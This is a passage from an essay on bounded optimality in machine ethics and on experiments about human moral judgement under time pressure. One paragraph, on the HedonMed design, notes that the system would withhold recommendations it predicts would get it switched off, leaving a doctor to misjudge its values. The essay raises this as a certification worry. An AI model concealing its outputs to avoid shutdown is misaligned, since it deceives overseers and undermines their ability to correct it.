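The combined program does best, even though the quick rule delays the simulation by a second. This is the reasoning behind anytime algorithms.

These proofs assume that the designer has measured the speed and quality of every procedure, and that each case leaves the machine equally able to handle the next. A mail sorter meets these conditions more easily than a robot in a ruined building. A rescue robot that drains its battery on the first victim, for example, is less able to help the next.

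### When is it worth finding out more?

Suppose the rescue robot can scan the rubble before it chooses between the lone victim and the group of three. The scan would show whether the route to the three is open, and there is an even chance that it is. An attempt to save them succeeds with probability 0.8 if the route is open and always fails if it is blocked, which is why the robot's chance of success without a scan is 0.4.

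Without a scan, the robot goes to the three and expects to save 1.2 lives. With a scan, it goes to the three only if the route is open, expecting to save 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 lives. Otherwise it goes to the lone victim and expects to save 0.9. Before the scan, the expected number is therefore

(0.5 × 2.4) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 1.65

If the scan takes no time, it raises the expected number of lives saved by 0.45. If the delay reduces everyone's chances by the same proportion, d, scanning is better as long as 1.65 × (1 − d) is greater than 1.2, or d is less than about 27%. If each minute removes a tenth of the remaining chance, a three-minute scan just about breaks even, and a four-minute scan saves fewer lives on average than not scanning.

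The robot should wait less time for a less reliable scanner. If the scanner is right 80% of the time, the expected number of lives saved falls to 1.41, and the robot should accept a loss of no more than about 15%. If it is right less than 62.5% of the time, even an instantaneous scan is useless, because the robot would do better to go to the three whatever the scan showed.

The same reasoning applies to further calculation. Suppose the robot's simulations suggest that one option would save 0.9 lives on average and the other 1.2. If more simulations could change each estimate by at most 0.1, they could not reverse the order, so the robot should stop calculating and act. If they could change each by 0.3, continuing might be worthwhile, depending on how likely a reversal is and how fast the victims are weakening.

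The robot can do these sums only if somebody has already estimated how often such routes are blocked, how reliable the scanner is and how quickly trapped people's chances of survival fall. Designers would have to base these estimates on earlier rescues, because the robot cannot learn them from the scan itself. Any errors in the estimates would affect the 27%.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

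The economist Herbert Simon studied agents with limited time and computing power decades before Russell and Subramanian. His best-known idea is satisficing, which means taking the first option found that meets a preset "aspiration level."

Satisficing can be the best procedure. Suppose a robot checks possible routes into a building one at a time. Each route's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there are always more routes to check, and each check takes time, which reduces the victim's chances by 0.02. The robot should take the first route with a chance of at least 0.8. At that level, one more check has a 20% chance of finding a better route, and the average improvement would be 0.1, so the expected gain is 0.02, equal to the loss from the time it takes. On average, the robot will check five routes and take one with a chance of 0.9, which the time spent reduces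 to 0.8.

If each check instead reduces utility by 0.08, the right aspiration level falls to 0.6. A utilitarian can therefore calculate what counts as "good enough" from how much waiting reduces utility. But Russell and Subramanian point out that Simon's approach varies only the aspiration level, not the agent's design. Bounded optimality also allows the designer to replace the search altogether, perhaps with a neural network that picks a fairly good route from a single camera image.

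Satisficing is much harder to defend as a criterion of rightness. Suppose the robot already knows that it can save 0.9 expected lives by going to the lone victim and 1.2 by going to the group, and the acceptable level is 0.8. Both options meet that level, so by this criterion the robot would act rightly if it went to the lone victim, even though going to the group would take no longer. The need to limit its search gives the robot no reason to ignore a better option it has already found.

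### A robot that chooses its own thinking time

Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, applies bounded optimality to machine ethics by modelling an "optimally-bounded" artificial moral agent. He adapts a standard textbook design for a learning machine. Sensors supply information, one component chooses the action, and others improve the robot's methods and suggest new things to try. A "critic" compares the robot's conduct with a standard people have set and gives them an explanation they can understand.

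The component that chooses the action contains an "ethical meta-reasoner", which sets how long the robot deliberates, based on the available resources and the expected utility. It also selects one or more ethical frameworks and the programs that will apply them. A care robot might deliberate for a tenth of a second when a patient is falling and for several minutes when one refuses her medicine.

Mabaso describes bounded-optimal moral agents as those that reach moral decisions from the information they can acquire, within the limits of their software. Every working robot fits this description, even one that decides badly. Russell and Subramanian set a much stricter condition, that no other program the machine could run would do better on average. A robot could have all of Mabaso's components and still fail this condition, for example by deliberating too long whenever a patient falls.

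Using expected utility to choose an ethical framework also raises a puzzle, because the meta-reasoner needs a measure of utility before it has chosen a theory of what is valuable. If the designer uses total well-being as the measure, the robot chooses among frameworks on utilitarian grounds, and the other frameworks are only quicker ways to produce good results. If she uses something else, she has already settled part of the moral question that the meta-reasoner was supposed to handle.

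Mabaso pairs the model with exemplarism rather than utilitarianism. Exemplarism is a form of virtue ethics that explains moral goodness by pointing to admirable people and holds that agents improve by following their example. He applies it to a teaching robot that must decide, for instance, when to reprimand a pupil. The model is neutral between ethical theories, though, so a utilitarian designer could keep the meta-reasoner and leave out the exemplars.

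He expects the design to suit narrow settings where the relevant information is available, such as driving, healthcare and loan approval. He thinks a robot using it would have difficulty with more abstract judgements. It might have a rule against lying, for example, but be unable to tell what counts as a lie.

### Two levels of moral thinking

The British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel", a fully informed act utilitarian with unlimited powers of thought, who has to bring up ordinary children. If the children tried to calculate the consequences of everything they did, they would often get it wrong, because they lack the time and information and would deceive themselves in their own favour. So the archangel teaches them good general principles, such as keeping promises and not hurting people, and also teaches them to think as he does, as far as they can.

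Hare calls everyday thinking with these principles the intuitive level, and thinking about consequences the critical level. People use critical thinking to settle conflicts between principles, to deal with cases so unusual that the principles may not fit, and, most importantly in Hare's view, to select the principles that people should learn. A robot's designers would do most of this selecting before anyone switched it on.

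Hare insisted that his principles were more than rules of thumb. He wanted children to feel the greatest repugnance at breaking them, so that they would follow the principles under stress. A robot feels no repugnance, but a designer could get a similar effect by making it break a rule only when the calculated gain exceeds a large margin.

The philosopher William Bauer has proposed a two-level artificial moral agent that gives priority to established moral rules and uses a utility calculator to resolve conflicts between them. He prefers this to a design by Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, who want robots to acquire virtues by learning from human conduct. Bauer argues that a two-level robot can have the most important features of the virtuous one, since it could also use machine learning to find new rules, and that it has further advantages.

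Even when a robot has time to calculate, it can do more harm by relying on fairly accurate calculations than by following a rule, if exceptions to the rule are rare. Suppose that following a rule gives the better result in 999 situations out of 1,000, that breaking it is better in the remaining one, and that the difference is always 10 units of well-being. Suppose also that the robot's calculations identify the better option 99% of the time. If the robot always acts on its calculations, it will wrongly break the rule in about ten of the 1,000 situations, losing about 100 units, and will gain only about 10 from the real exception, so it would do better never to break the rule.

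Following the calculator everywhere would be worthwhile only if it were wrong less than once in 1,000 times. If the robot could instead pick out ten situations that include the real exception, and used the calculator only in those, it would gain about 10 units on average and lose about 1. In this example, knowing when to calculate helps the robot much more than a slightly better calculator would.

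### What should set off the calculator?

A program can easily detect a conflict between rules if the designer has stated them precisely. In the collapsed building, the only route to the group of three may cross a slab that will crush the lone victim if the robot drives over it. A robot with the rules "never drive over a person" and "go to the largest group" cannot follow both, so it calculates which action to take.

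However, whether rules conflict depends on which rules the designer included. A robot that has only the rule "go to the largest group" will detect no conflict at the slab, and will kill the lone victim without calculating. If the designer adds "never increase anyone's risk" to a robot car's rules, the car will face a conflict whenever it passes a cyclist, and the calculator will run almost continuously. So when choosing rules, the designer also has to consider how often they will conflict.

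Hare's unusual cases are harder, because the rules may agree and still be wrong. Software can compare the robot's sensor readings with those from its tests and raise an alarm when they differ a lot. This would probably catch a flooded basement, but it would miss a dangerous situation that looks ordinary. A household robot with the rule "do not wake a sleeping owner" might detect nothing strange about an owner who has lost consciousness in her armchair. A more sensitive alarm would go off too often, because almost every situation is new in some detail, so the designer has to decide which details matter.

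Besides its rules and its calculator, a two-level robot needs a fallback for when the rules conflict and there is no time to calculate. With half a second left, it might use a fixed order of priority among its rules or choose at random.

### Who certifies the rules?

In Hare's story, the archangel chooses the principles, so we know they are good. We can't be as sure of a robot's rules, because people choose them. Bauer wants to start from established moral rules, which is sensible because they draw on long experience. But those rules suit human abilities and failings, and a robot may need rules that people do not, such as one against trusting a camera after a collision.

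Bounded optimality suggests that a better test would evaluate the whole program in the conditions where it will run. Inspectors would have to test the rules together with the trigger, the calculator and the fallback, because a rule that works well by itself may cause trouble if it sets off the calculator too often. They would also need a large, realistic set of emergencies and an agreed way to score the results. So even this test requires someone to settle moral questions, such as how to weigh a death against a severe injury.

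The best program may also be difficult to inspect. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best decision procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A regulator can read twenty rules in an afternoon, but not the millions of numbers in a neural network. A utilitarian might reasonably accept a program that does slightly less good on average if inspectors can predict its mistakes.

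Certification becomes less reliable if the robot can revise its own rules. Hare thought principles should change when circumstances do, and a robot could use its calculator to propose new ones. But any errors in the calculator would then enter the rules meant to protect people from those errors. It would be safer if the robot stored its proposals and people tested them before it used them.

Hooker objects to settling conflicts between rules by calculation, partly because people would lose confidence in the rules. Bauer replies that a machine's confidence is not an issue, and he thinks a calculator that settles conflicts could even make people more confident. He may underestimate the problem, because the people who must trust a rescue robot's promises cannot see its calculations. The damage to trust is another reason for a large margin.

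### Does deciding when to calculate start a regress?

It seems that to choose well, a robot must first decide whether to calculate. But that decision also takes time. Should the robot first decide whether to spend that time, and before that, whether to spend time deciding that?

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good recommended maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian interpret this as finding the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision. They object that working out how best to deliberate also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. It took only a few multiplications in the scan example, but a robot that could make any of ten scans in any order would have more than 3.6 million orders to compare, even counting only those that use all ten.

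Designers can avoid an endless regress of calculations about whether to calculate by choosing the robot's program in advance. A designer might work out that scanning is worthwhile if it takes less than three minutes, and program the robot with that rule. The robot then compares the expected scanning time with the limit and either scans or does not. It doesn't calculate whether the comparison is worthwhile, just as a thermostat doesn't calculate whether to read the temperature. The limit may be badly chosen, but the robot always reaches a decision.

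The designer has limits too, and she must decide how long to spend looking for a better program. But she can work when nobody is waiting to be rescued, and an hour of her work can improve thousands of later rescues. She can stop when further work seems unlikely to help much. The regress is therefore no reason to think that bounded robots cannot work, although it does mean that most designers will end up with a good program that nobody has shown to be the best.

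### Serafimova's criticism

In *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA*, Serafimova (2022) compares Bauer's robot with Howard and Muntean's and finds serious problems in both. She traces them to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning, and is particularly concerned about analogies between human morality and its supposed replication by machines.

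Her warning applies to some of the language of two-level utilitarianism. Hare's principles work through upbringing, habit and repugnance. Storing a list of rules and calling it the "intuitive level" does not give a robot intuitions. The robot may lack the abilities that let a person see that a rule is out of place, for instance by noticing fear on somebody's face.

The criticism seems to be a bigger problem for Howard and Muntean than for Bauer. According to Mabaso, they train a population of neural networks on data about human moral behaviour, keep and combine the best performers, and repeat this until the results come close enough to human conduct. Without the analogy with human learning, there is little reason to call the result virtue. A utilitarian can defend a two-level robot without the analogy if it does more good than the alternatives, for example by saving more people, even if its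 rules don't resemble a conscience.

### Calculating first

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, also draw on Hare but give calculation priority. They argue that human agents have one overriding duty, "to satisfice expected welfare", and that artificial agents have the same duties as human ones. They imagine a medical assistant called HedonMed that would act on this duty.

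HedonMed differs from EthEl, a robot that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson designed to remind a patient to take her medicine. EthEl scores each action on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. When the patient is only an hour late and in no danger, a reminder scores 0, 0 and −1, while saying nothing scores 0, 0 and 2, so EthEl stays silent. As the danger grows, the first two scores for a reminder rise to 2, and EthEl reminds her. HedonMed counts the patient's control over her life as a large part of her welfare instead of treating respect for autonomy as a separate duty, and on rare occasions it would override even a fully autonomous refusal.

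HedonMed starts by calculating. If its internal clock shows that it cannot finish in time, or if it lacks information, it uses rules like Hare's. It then keeps calculating and replaces the rule's answer if it finds a better one. Lucas and Comstock, borrowing from the philosopher Gary Varner, compare such rules to the instrument landing system that guides pilots when they cannot see the runway.

This arrangement works for reminders, because a robot that wrongly kept quiet can still speak ten minutes later. It works less well for irreversible acts, because if a rescue robot follows a rule and drives across the slab, finding a better answer a minute later will not help the person underneath. Calculating first also exposes HedonMed to the problem of rare exceptions, since a calculator that is right 99% of the time could still break good rules far more often than it should. Lucas and Comstock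 assume that the mature HedonMed will have complete information and calculate accurately, but they concede that the necessary technology does not exist.

Under their account of satisficing, a decision is adequate if it makes some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness". But in one of their examples, a doctor gives medicine to Peter, who would die without it, and leaves Paul in tolerable pain. Paul is unhappier as a result, so the decision they recommend fails their own test. They could fix the test by requiring a certain total of well-being instead, but they do not say what that total should be.

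HedonMed also gets little of the speed that makes satisficing attractive, because it is supposed to find all the satisfactory actions, consider every relevant factor and take no short cuts. Simon's agent saves time by stopping at the first option that is good enough, whereas a machine that examines every option might as well choose the best. At the end of the paper, Lucas and Comstock say that such machines will have only the duty to produce the greatest good, which means maximising rather than satisficing.

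If HedonMed calculates that people will find a recommendation so inhumane that they will switch the machine off, it has a decisive reason to withhold that recommendation. A doctor checking its advice would then see only the answers it predicted she would accept, and could easily conclude that its values matched hers when they did not. This would worry anyone who has to certify the machine.

### Breadth, depth and moral regret

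All these designs ration computing time, but a robot also has to decide whether to use that time to consider more people or to look further ahead. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a mathematical model of that choice.

One approach represents a moral situation as a network. Each node is a person or another being whose condition matters, and a link joins two nodes if one can directly affect the other. The robot may merge several nodes into a group, but it must then treat everyone in the group alike. The breadth of its model, b, is the number of nodes plus the number of links. The depth, H, is the number of time steps the robot looks ahead.

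Representing more people and links takes resources, and so does following them through time. Kanwal and colleagues assume a simple formula for the total:

cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. If α, β and p are all 1 and the robot can afford a cost of 100, a model with a breadth of 10 lets it look nine steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look four steps ahead, and with a breadth of 50 only one.

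They measure the damage from these limits as moral regret, which is the value of the best action an agent with unlimited resources would find, minus the value of the action the limited agent chooses. They define moral progress as reducing expected regret without using more resources. Since the value an unlimited agent could achieve does not depend on the robot's program, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value. The best strategy is therefore bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense, at least among strategies that fit this model.

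A worked example concerns a website with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads through the network. Higher values, meaning less negative ones, are better:

| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
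|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because this quickly stops extremism from reaching the moderates. Over a longer period, the connector's resentment spreads to everyone and does more harm than the sanction prevented. The regret is about 0.32.

Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the moderator merges the connector with the extremists, it can no longer sanction them separately, and looking further ahead will not remove the regret. Merging the two extremists into one group and the two moderates into another does no harm, because the best action is still available, and it makes the model smaller. The rescue robot similarly treats the three trapped people as a unit. This is harmless if they will live or die together, but it could be fatal if one of them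 is within easy reach.

### How much of the model is proved?

Kanwal and colleagues give short proofs that the computing resources needed to represent a situation grow at least in proportion to its breadth, and that those needed to reason about it grow at least in proportion to breadth times depth. However, they introduce these results as conjectures, and the second proof assumes that the robot simulates every step. Some systems do not require this. In the website example, each person's next state is a weighted sum of the present states, so a program could calculate the value over unlimited time by solving a set of equations.

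The trade-off between breadth and depth follows by simple algebra from their assumed formula for the amount of computing required, which deliberately leaves out the work of comparing alternative plans. With ten possible actions at every step, a robot that compared all its plans would need more than ten times as much computing to look one step further. With about the same amount of computing, it could instead consider a network of people ten times as large. Under these conditions, a designer might do better to have the robot consider more people rather than look further ahead.

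The website example shows that limited depth or breadth can reverse a decision, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the moderator knows exactly how resentment spreads and how bad each result is. A robot may make its largest errors in estimating those things.

The model also leaves out the meta-reasoner. The rule that sets breadth and depth receives the complete state of the world as input, and the budget does not include the computation needed to apply the rule. A real robot would have to choose breadth and depth from partial information and use some of its budget to do so. Russell and Subramanian's definition avoids this omission because it counts everything the program does.

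### Are moral theories only strategies for different problems?

The most ambitious part of *Bounded Morality* is its account of ethical theories. Kanwal and colleagues propose that the theories are strategies that use limited resources efficiently in different circumstances, and not rival accounts of moral truth:

- **Act utilitarianism** considers many people to a moderate depth and adds up their welfare. It suits large groups whose members affect one another only weakly.
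- **Deontology** uses strict rules to exclude most plans, which saves searching.
- **Contractualism**, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, considers a few people in depth and protects whoever would do worst.
- **Virtue ethics** relies on trained dispositions and does not look ahead at all, so it works when there is no time to think.
- **Care ethics** concentrates on a small circle of people who depend closely on one another.

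They call this picture a set of "conceptual caricatures", and their proofs do not establish it, but it is still a useful guide for designers. A robot with a tenth of a second to act might need a trained reaction, while one with five minutes and three patients could think about each patient in depth. The proposal also explains how two people with the same values can disagree, if one has considered more people and the other has looked further ahead.

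It is much less convincing as an account of what the theories are. If they differed only in how they saved resources, they should agree once resources were unlimited. Suppose one option gives Ann 10 units of well-being and Ben 1, and another gives each of them 4. A utilitarian chooses the first, because its total is 11 rather than 8. The contractualist formula in the model ranks options by how the worst-off person does, so it ranks the second higher, since that person gets 4 rather than 1. Both calculations are trivial, so a faster computer would not make the two theories agree.

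The standard for measuring regret is not neutral between the theories. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for particular values, but they define the true value of an action as a sum of welfare over individuals, relationships and time, with later welfare counting for less. Their model of act utilitarianism uses the same sum but stops after a limited number of steps. If a contractualist robot gives Ann and Ben 4 units each, it is assigned a regret of 3, even though a contractualist would say the robot made no mistake.

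## How do people make moral decisions under time pressure?

Human rescuers also have to act before they can work out every consequence. In 2007 Wesley Autrey, a construction worker, saw a stranger fall onto the New York subway tracks as a train came in. He threw himself on top of the man and held him down in the trench between the rails, and both survived. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, quote him as saying, "I just saw someone who needed help". Autrey had a split second to act, which was too little time to estimate the probability that the train would clear two bodies, as an expected-utility calculation would require.

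Psychologists cannot easily stage emergencies that force a moral decision, so they have mostly studied what people say about sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In these studies, they have varied how much time or attention people can give to their answers.

### The dual-process account

In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues tried to explain why people respond differently to two versions of the runaway tram dilemma. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the tram from five workmen to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, she can save the five only by pushing a man in front of the tram. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people approve of diverting the tram and few approve of pushing the man.

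Greene proposed that two processes produce moral judgements. The thought of pushing someone to his death triggers a fast emotional reaction against it. Slower, controlled reasoning compares the number of lives at stake and favours pushing, but it has to override the first reaction. Pulling a switch provokes much less emotion, so reasoning can override it more easily.

The early evidence came from brain scans. Dilemmas that involved direct physical harm produced more activity in areas that researchers then linked to emotion, while other dilemmas produced more in areas linked to working memory. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 scans differed between kinds of dilemma, not between people who approved of the harm and people who refused. The same areas are active in many other tasks, so their activity is weak evidence of which process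 was at work.

On this account, approving of harm for the greater good takes slow reasoning, so people who are hurried or distracted should approve of it less often.

### Distraction and deadlines

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested how distraction affects moral judgment in 82 people. Participants judged dilemmas while digits ran across the screen, and they had to press a key at every 5. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second but did not slow their refusals. They gave just as many utilitarian answers with the task as without it, so the experiment confirmed the predicted delay but not the predicted drop in utilitarian answers.

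Suter and Hertwig gave 67 students ten dilemmas, with either an eight-second limit for each answer or a compulsory three-minute wait. The deadline made a difference only in the three dilemmas where somebody uses force on an innocent person as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. Hurried students refused to use force in 52% of these cases and the others in 31%, a difference of about 0.6 refusals per student. In a second experiment, the researchers told 80 students either to answer quickly or to think carefully, and found almost the same gap (50% against 32%).

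Another group of students spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They refused in 31% of the cases, the same rate as those who had deliberated, so they did not need to spend the time adding up lives. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control the first reaction. Alternatively, the alarm may fade after a few minutes, whatever people are thinking about.

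Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had at most 35 seconds for each of four dilemmas, and half had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. The table gives the percentage who approved of the harmful act:

| Dilemma | Time limit | Enforced wait |
|---|---|---|
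| Switch | 66 | 59 |
| Footbridge | 25 | 15 |
| Poisonous fumes | 59 | 55 |
| Lifeboat | 46 | 51 |
| Average | 48.6 | 45.3 |

The difference in the averages could easily be due to chance. In the footbridge case, where Greene's account predicts the clearest drop in approval, hurried people approved more often. A further experiment with 311 students under mental load also found no overall effect.

The 35-second limit included reading time. Suter and Hertwig's students took about 27 seconds to read a dilemma, so if reading took as long here, people had roughly the same eight seconds left to decide. The check on whether the deadline worked is less convincing. Tinghög and colleagues showed that hurried people answered more intuitively when choosing between two bowls of jellybeans, but that task had a seven-second limit, so the result does not show that 35 seconds had the same effect on a moral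 dilemma.

Even so, the time limit affected approval much less than the choice of dilemma did. Approval was 41 percentage points higher for the switch than for the push under the time limit, and 44 points higher without it. Small changes to a story could matter as much. When the lifeboat passenger was injured and certain to die anyway, about 71% of the Swedish students in the load experiment approved of throwing him overboard. Only about 21% of a later group approved when the story left out those details. A utilitarian would have given the same answer to both versions if the boat would otherwise have sunk with everyone in it, because the passenger would have died either way.

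### What survives of the account

Bago and De Neys, in *The intuitive greater good* (2019), asked people for two answers to each dilemma, the first that came to mind and another after careful thought. If reasoning corrects intuition, most utilitarian answers should appear only the second time. According to Quinlan and Cohen's summary, about 74% of the pairs were utilitarian both times, 10% were refusals both times, and only 11% changed from a refusal to a utilitarian answer. So in roughly seven in eight of the pairs that ended with a utilitarian answer, the first answer was also utilitarian.

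Greene has since given up part of the theory. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that the conflict in sacrificial dilemmas is not between a fast process and a slow one. He still believes there are two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, and bases this mainly on studies of people with brain damage. In one study, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region Greene connects with emotional reactions, approved of acts such as pushing the man more often than healthy people did. Six patients is a very small sample, and some critics took the same result as evidence against the theory.

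Gürçay and Baron proposed a simpler explanation, in which both considerations come to mind at once and conflict. Answers are slow when the two are about equally strong, whichever one wins. Their analysis of 26 experiments supports this, because response time did not reliably predict whether an answer was utilitarian. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, from 2025, still treats the effect of distraction as unsettled. Kanwal and colleagues are therefore relying on a disputed finding when they say that time pressure and mental load selectively impair deeper moral reasoning.

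The evidence still supports the idea that people feel a conflict between a strong reluctance to harm someone directly and a concern for how many people live. The claim about timing is poorly supported, so we cannot assume that a person in a hurry follows rules, or that she would make a utilitarian choice if she had another minute.

More time to think does not necessarily improve a moral decision. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition. Everybody on the Titanic had time to think, because the ship took nearly three hours to sink. Suter and Hertwig cite a study of the records which found that the crew's survival rate was 18% higher than the passengers', and concluded that the crew had used their better access to information and lifeboats to save themselves.

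Quinlan and Cohen's more basic objection is that an answer doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. If half the people in an experiment would pull the switch, researchers usually count that half as utilitarian. But everyone might have answered at random, or everyone might have tried to maximise lives saved and made mistakes. Some may have asked what a decent person would do. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy human moral reasoning into a robot, because the same answers could come from very different procedures.

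### Driving with one second to choose

Judging a story is also very different from acting. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The 17 kinds of obstacle included objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Drivers had four seconds to choose in one set of trials and one second in another.

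The trials with an empty lane showed how often drivers made mistakes, since hardly anyone would hit an obstacle on purpose. Drivers hit the obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and in 12.0% when they had one. Random key presses would hit it half the time, so we would expect a 12% error rate if drivers were guessing in 24% of the trials and in control in the other 76%.

The researchers then fitted a model that gave each obstacle a single value and predicted choices from the difference between the two obstacles' values. It predicted about 92% of choices when drivers had four seconds to decide and 81% when they had one. The gaps between the fitted values were also about half as large with one second, as we would expect if more of the choices were mistakes. There is good evidence that time pressure made the drivers less consistent, but little evidence that it changed their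 values.

Hurried drivers also changed lanes more often, averaging 1.04 changes per trial compared with 0.82 for drivers with more time. Since the experimenters balanced the starting lanes, a driver who knew what she wanted would have needed to change lanes in only about half the trials. Winfield's rescue robots similarly lost time by turning back and forth between two people in danger.

*How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual and written versions of traffic dilemmas and found largely the same choices, so it apparently matters little that the drivers saw the road instead of reading about it. The footbridge case is different. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 10% of people approved of pushing the man when they read the story, while up to 70% pushed him in virtual reality. One explanation is that readers focus on the act of pushing, whereas people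 who can see the tram coming focus on the harm it is about to cause.

### Shocks to mice and offers of help

In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues let some participants believe that the harm was real. As Quinlan and Cohen describe it, each of them sat in front of two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse. Of the participants who only read about the situation, 34% said they would leave the five to be shocked, but only 16% of those facing the cages did so. Participants' answers to questionnaires about hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

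In this experiment, pressing the button was both the way to reduce the harm and the only way to do anything, so the results do not establish that people are more utilitarian when the stakes are real. Quinlan and Cohen suggest that a real situation may instead make people more willing to act. The stakes were also mild, and someone who redirects a shock to a mouse might still refuse to kill a person.

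In most emergencies, as in Autrey's, people must decide whether to risk or give up something of their own to help, rather than whether to sacrifice a bystander. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 150 students thirty everyday cases in which somebody is in danger and the student is busy with something important. Students chose to help in 34% of the cases with no time limit, 62% with three seconds to decide, and 69% with 1.9 seconds.

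That is a very large effect, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The cases were imaginary, so people gave up nothing by helping. The published effect size (0.34) is also about half of what the reported test statistic implies, so the figures need checking. Tinghög and colleagues had also let people keep a small sum or give it to charity, with a chance that the choice would be carried out. People with seven seconds to decide donated in 44% of the choices and people who had to wait donated in 46%, which is practically no difference.

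Zhang and Huang's second experiment varied who needed help. With no time limit, students helped a friend in 91% of cases and a stranger in 19%. When they had 1.9 seconds to decide, they helped a friend in 98% of cases and a stranger in 35%. The time limit raised both rates, but most of the preference for friends remained. An impartial utilitarian would have to justify that preference by its effects, for instance by arguing that people know best what their friends need.

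### Simple rules that fit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people make quick moral decisions mostly by following simple rules, or heuristics, rather than through two competing systems. Examples include "do what your companions do" and "if there is a default, leave it alone". People usually follow these rules without noticing, and the same rule can lead to admirable or terrible conduct depending on the situation, so to predict what someone will do, we need to know their surroundings as well as their character.

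One of Gigerenzer's examples is the rule "don't break ranks". Soldiers under fire depend on each other, and a unit protects its members better when everyone stays at his post than when each man decides for himself whether to stay. In July 1942 the men of a German police battalion were ordered to massacre the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów. Their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, but only about a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward at first. Antisemitism, fear and obedience may all have played a part, but Gigerenzer thinks the same rule helps to explain why so few stepped forward when they had permission.

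Gigerenzer's account suits hurried decisions well, because copying a companion takes almost no time. It is harder to test, since a researcher can usually find a rule afterwards that fits what people did. The account is informative only if it predicts which rule people will use in which surroundings.

Hardly anyone has ever had to choose between two lanes with a person in each, so the drivers in the laboratory were relying on whatever rules they had developed for ordinary traffic. Poor performance on a strange task is weak evidence that those rules are bad.

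### Are people optimally bounded?

People manage to act in emergencies, which may suggest that they are already optimally bounded, meaning that they decide as well as any agent with a human brain could. Showing this would require specifying a goal, because a way of deciding can only be best for some purpose.

Moral thinking might aim at total well-being. The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues have proposed a different aim in a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. They suggest that it aims at what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate properly. Real negotiation is usually far too slow, so people approximate the result. They may follow an existing rule, imagine how the bargaining would go, or ask what would happen if everybody felt free to act the same way. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) classes that last method as probably slow,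 because it takes a lot of information about the particular case. A person with one second to decide would presumably have to fall back on a rule.

The two goals can agree. Suppose the four people in the collapsed building had chosen a policy for the rescuer beforehand, when each had one chance in four of being the lone victim:

- if the rescuer goes to the group: ¾ × 0.4 = 0.3 chance of survival for each person
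- if the rescuer goes to the lone victim: ¼ × 0.9 = 0.225

All four would choose the first policy, and so would a utilitarian. But if they negotiate after the collapse, when they know where they are, the lone victim has no reason to accept that policy, because she will certainly die under it. They might agree to toss a coin, which gives her a 0.45 chance of survival and each of the others 0.2. A rescuer who tosses the coin saves 0.15 fewer lives on average, which is worse if the goal is total well-being but may be right if the goal is agreement.

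Levine's proposal also has to specify what the imagined parties know and how much bargaining power each has. Otherwise, almost any conduct could count as approximating some agreement. Utilitarians have a similar freedom in choosing the scale of well-being. In both cases, a researcher who picks the goal after seeing what people do can make any behavior look optimal.

The experiments described here cannot distinguish between the two goals. They sort answers into those that save more lives and those that avoid doing harm, and someone thinking about what everyone would accept could give either answer. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that artificial systems consider what everyone would accept. That recommendation could be sound even if people do not think this way.

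Mistakes alone would not refute the claim that people are optimally bounded. A driver with one second to react may hit an obstacle she wanted to miss, because nerves and muscles are slow, and no way of deciding could prevent every such error. To show that she falls short of the optimum, we would have to find a better method that she could use. The extra lane changes suggest that picking a lane once and staying in it might work better. Researchers could teach half the drivers to do this and see whether they hit fewer obstacles than the rest when the other lane is empty. If they did, the untrained drivers were not doing the best a human brain can do, at least in that task.

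## How can a robot's moral decisions be compared with a person's?

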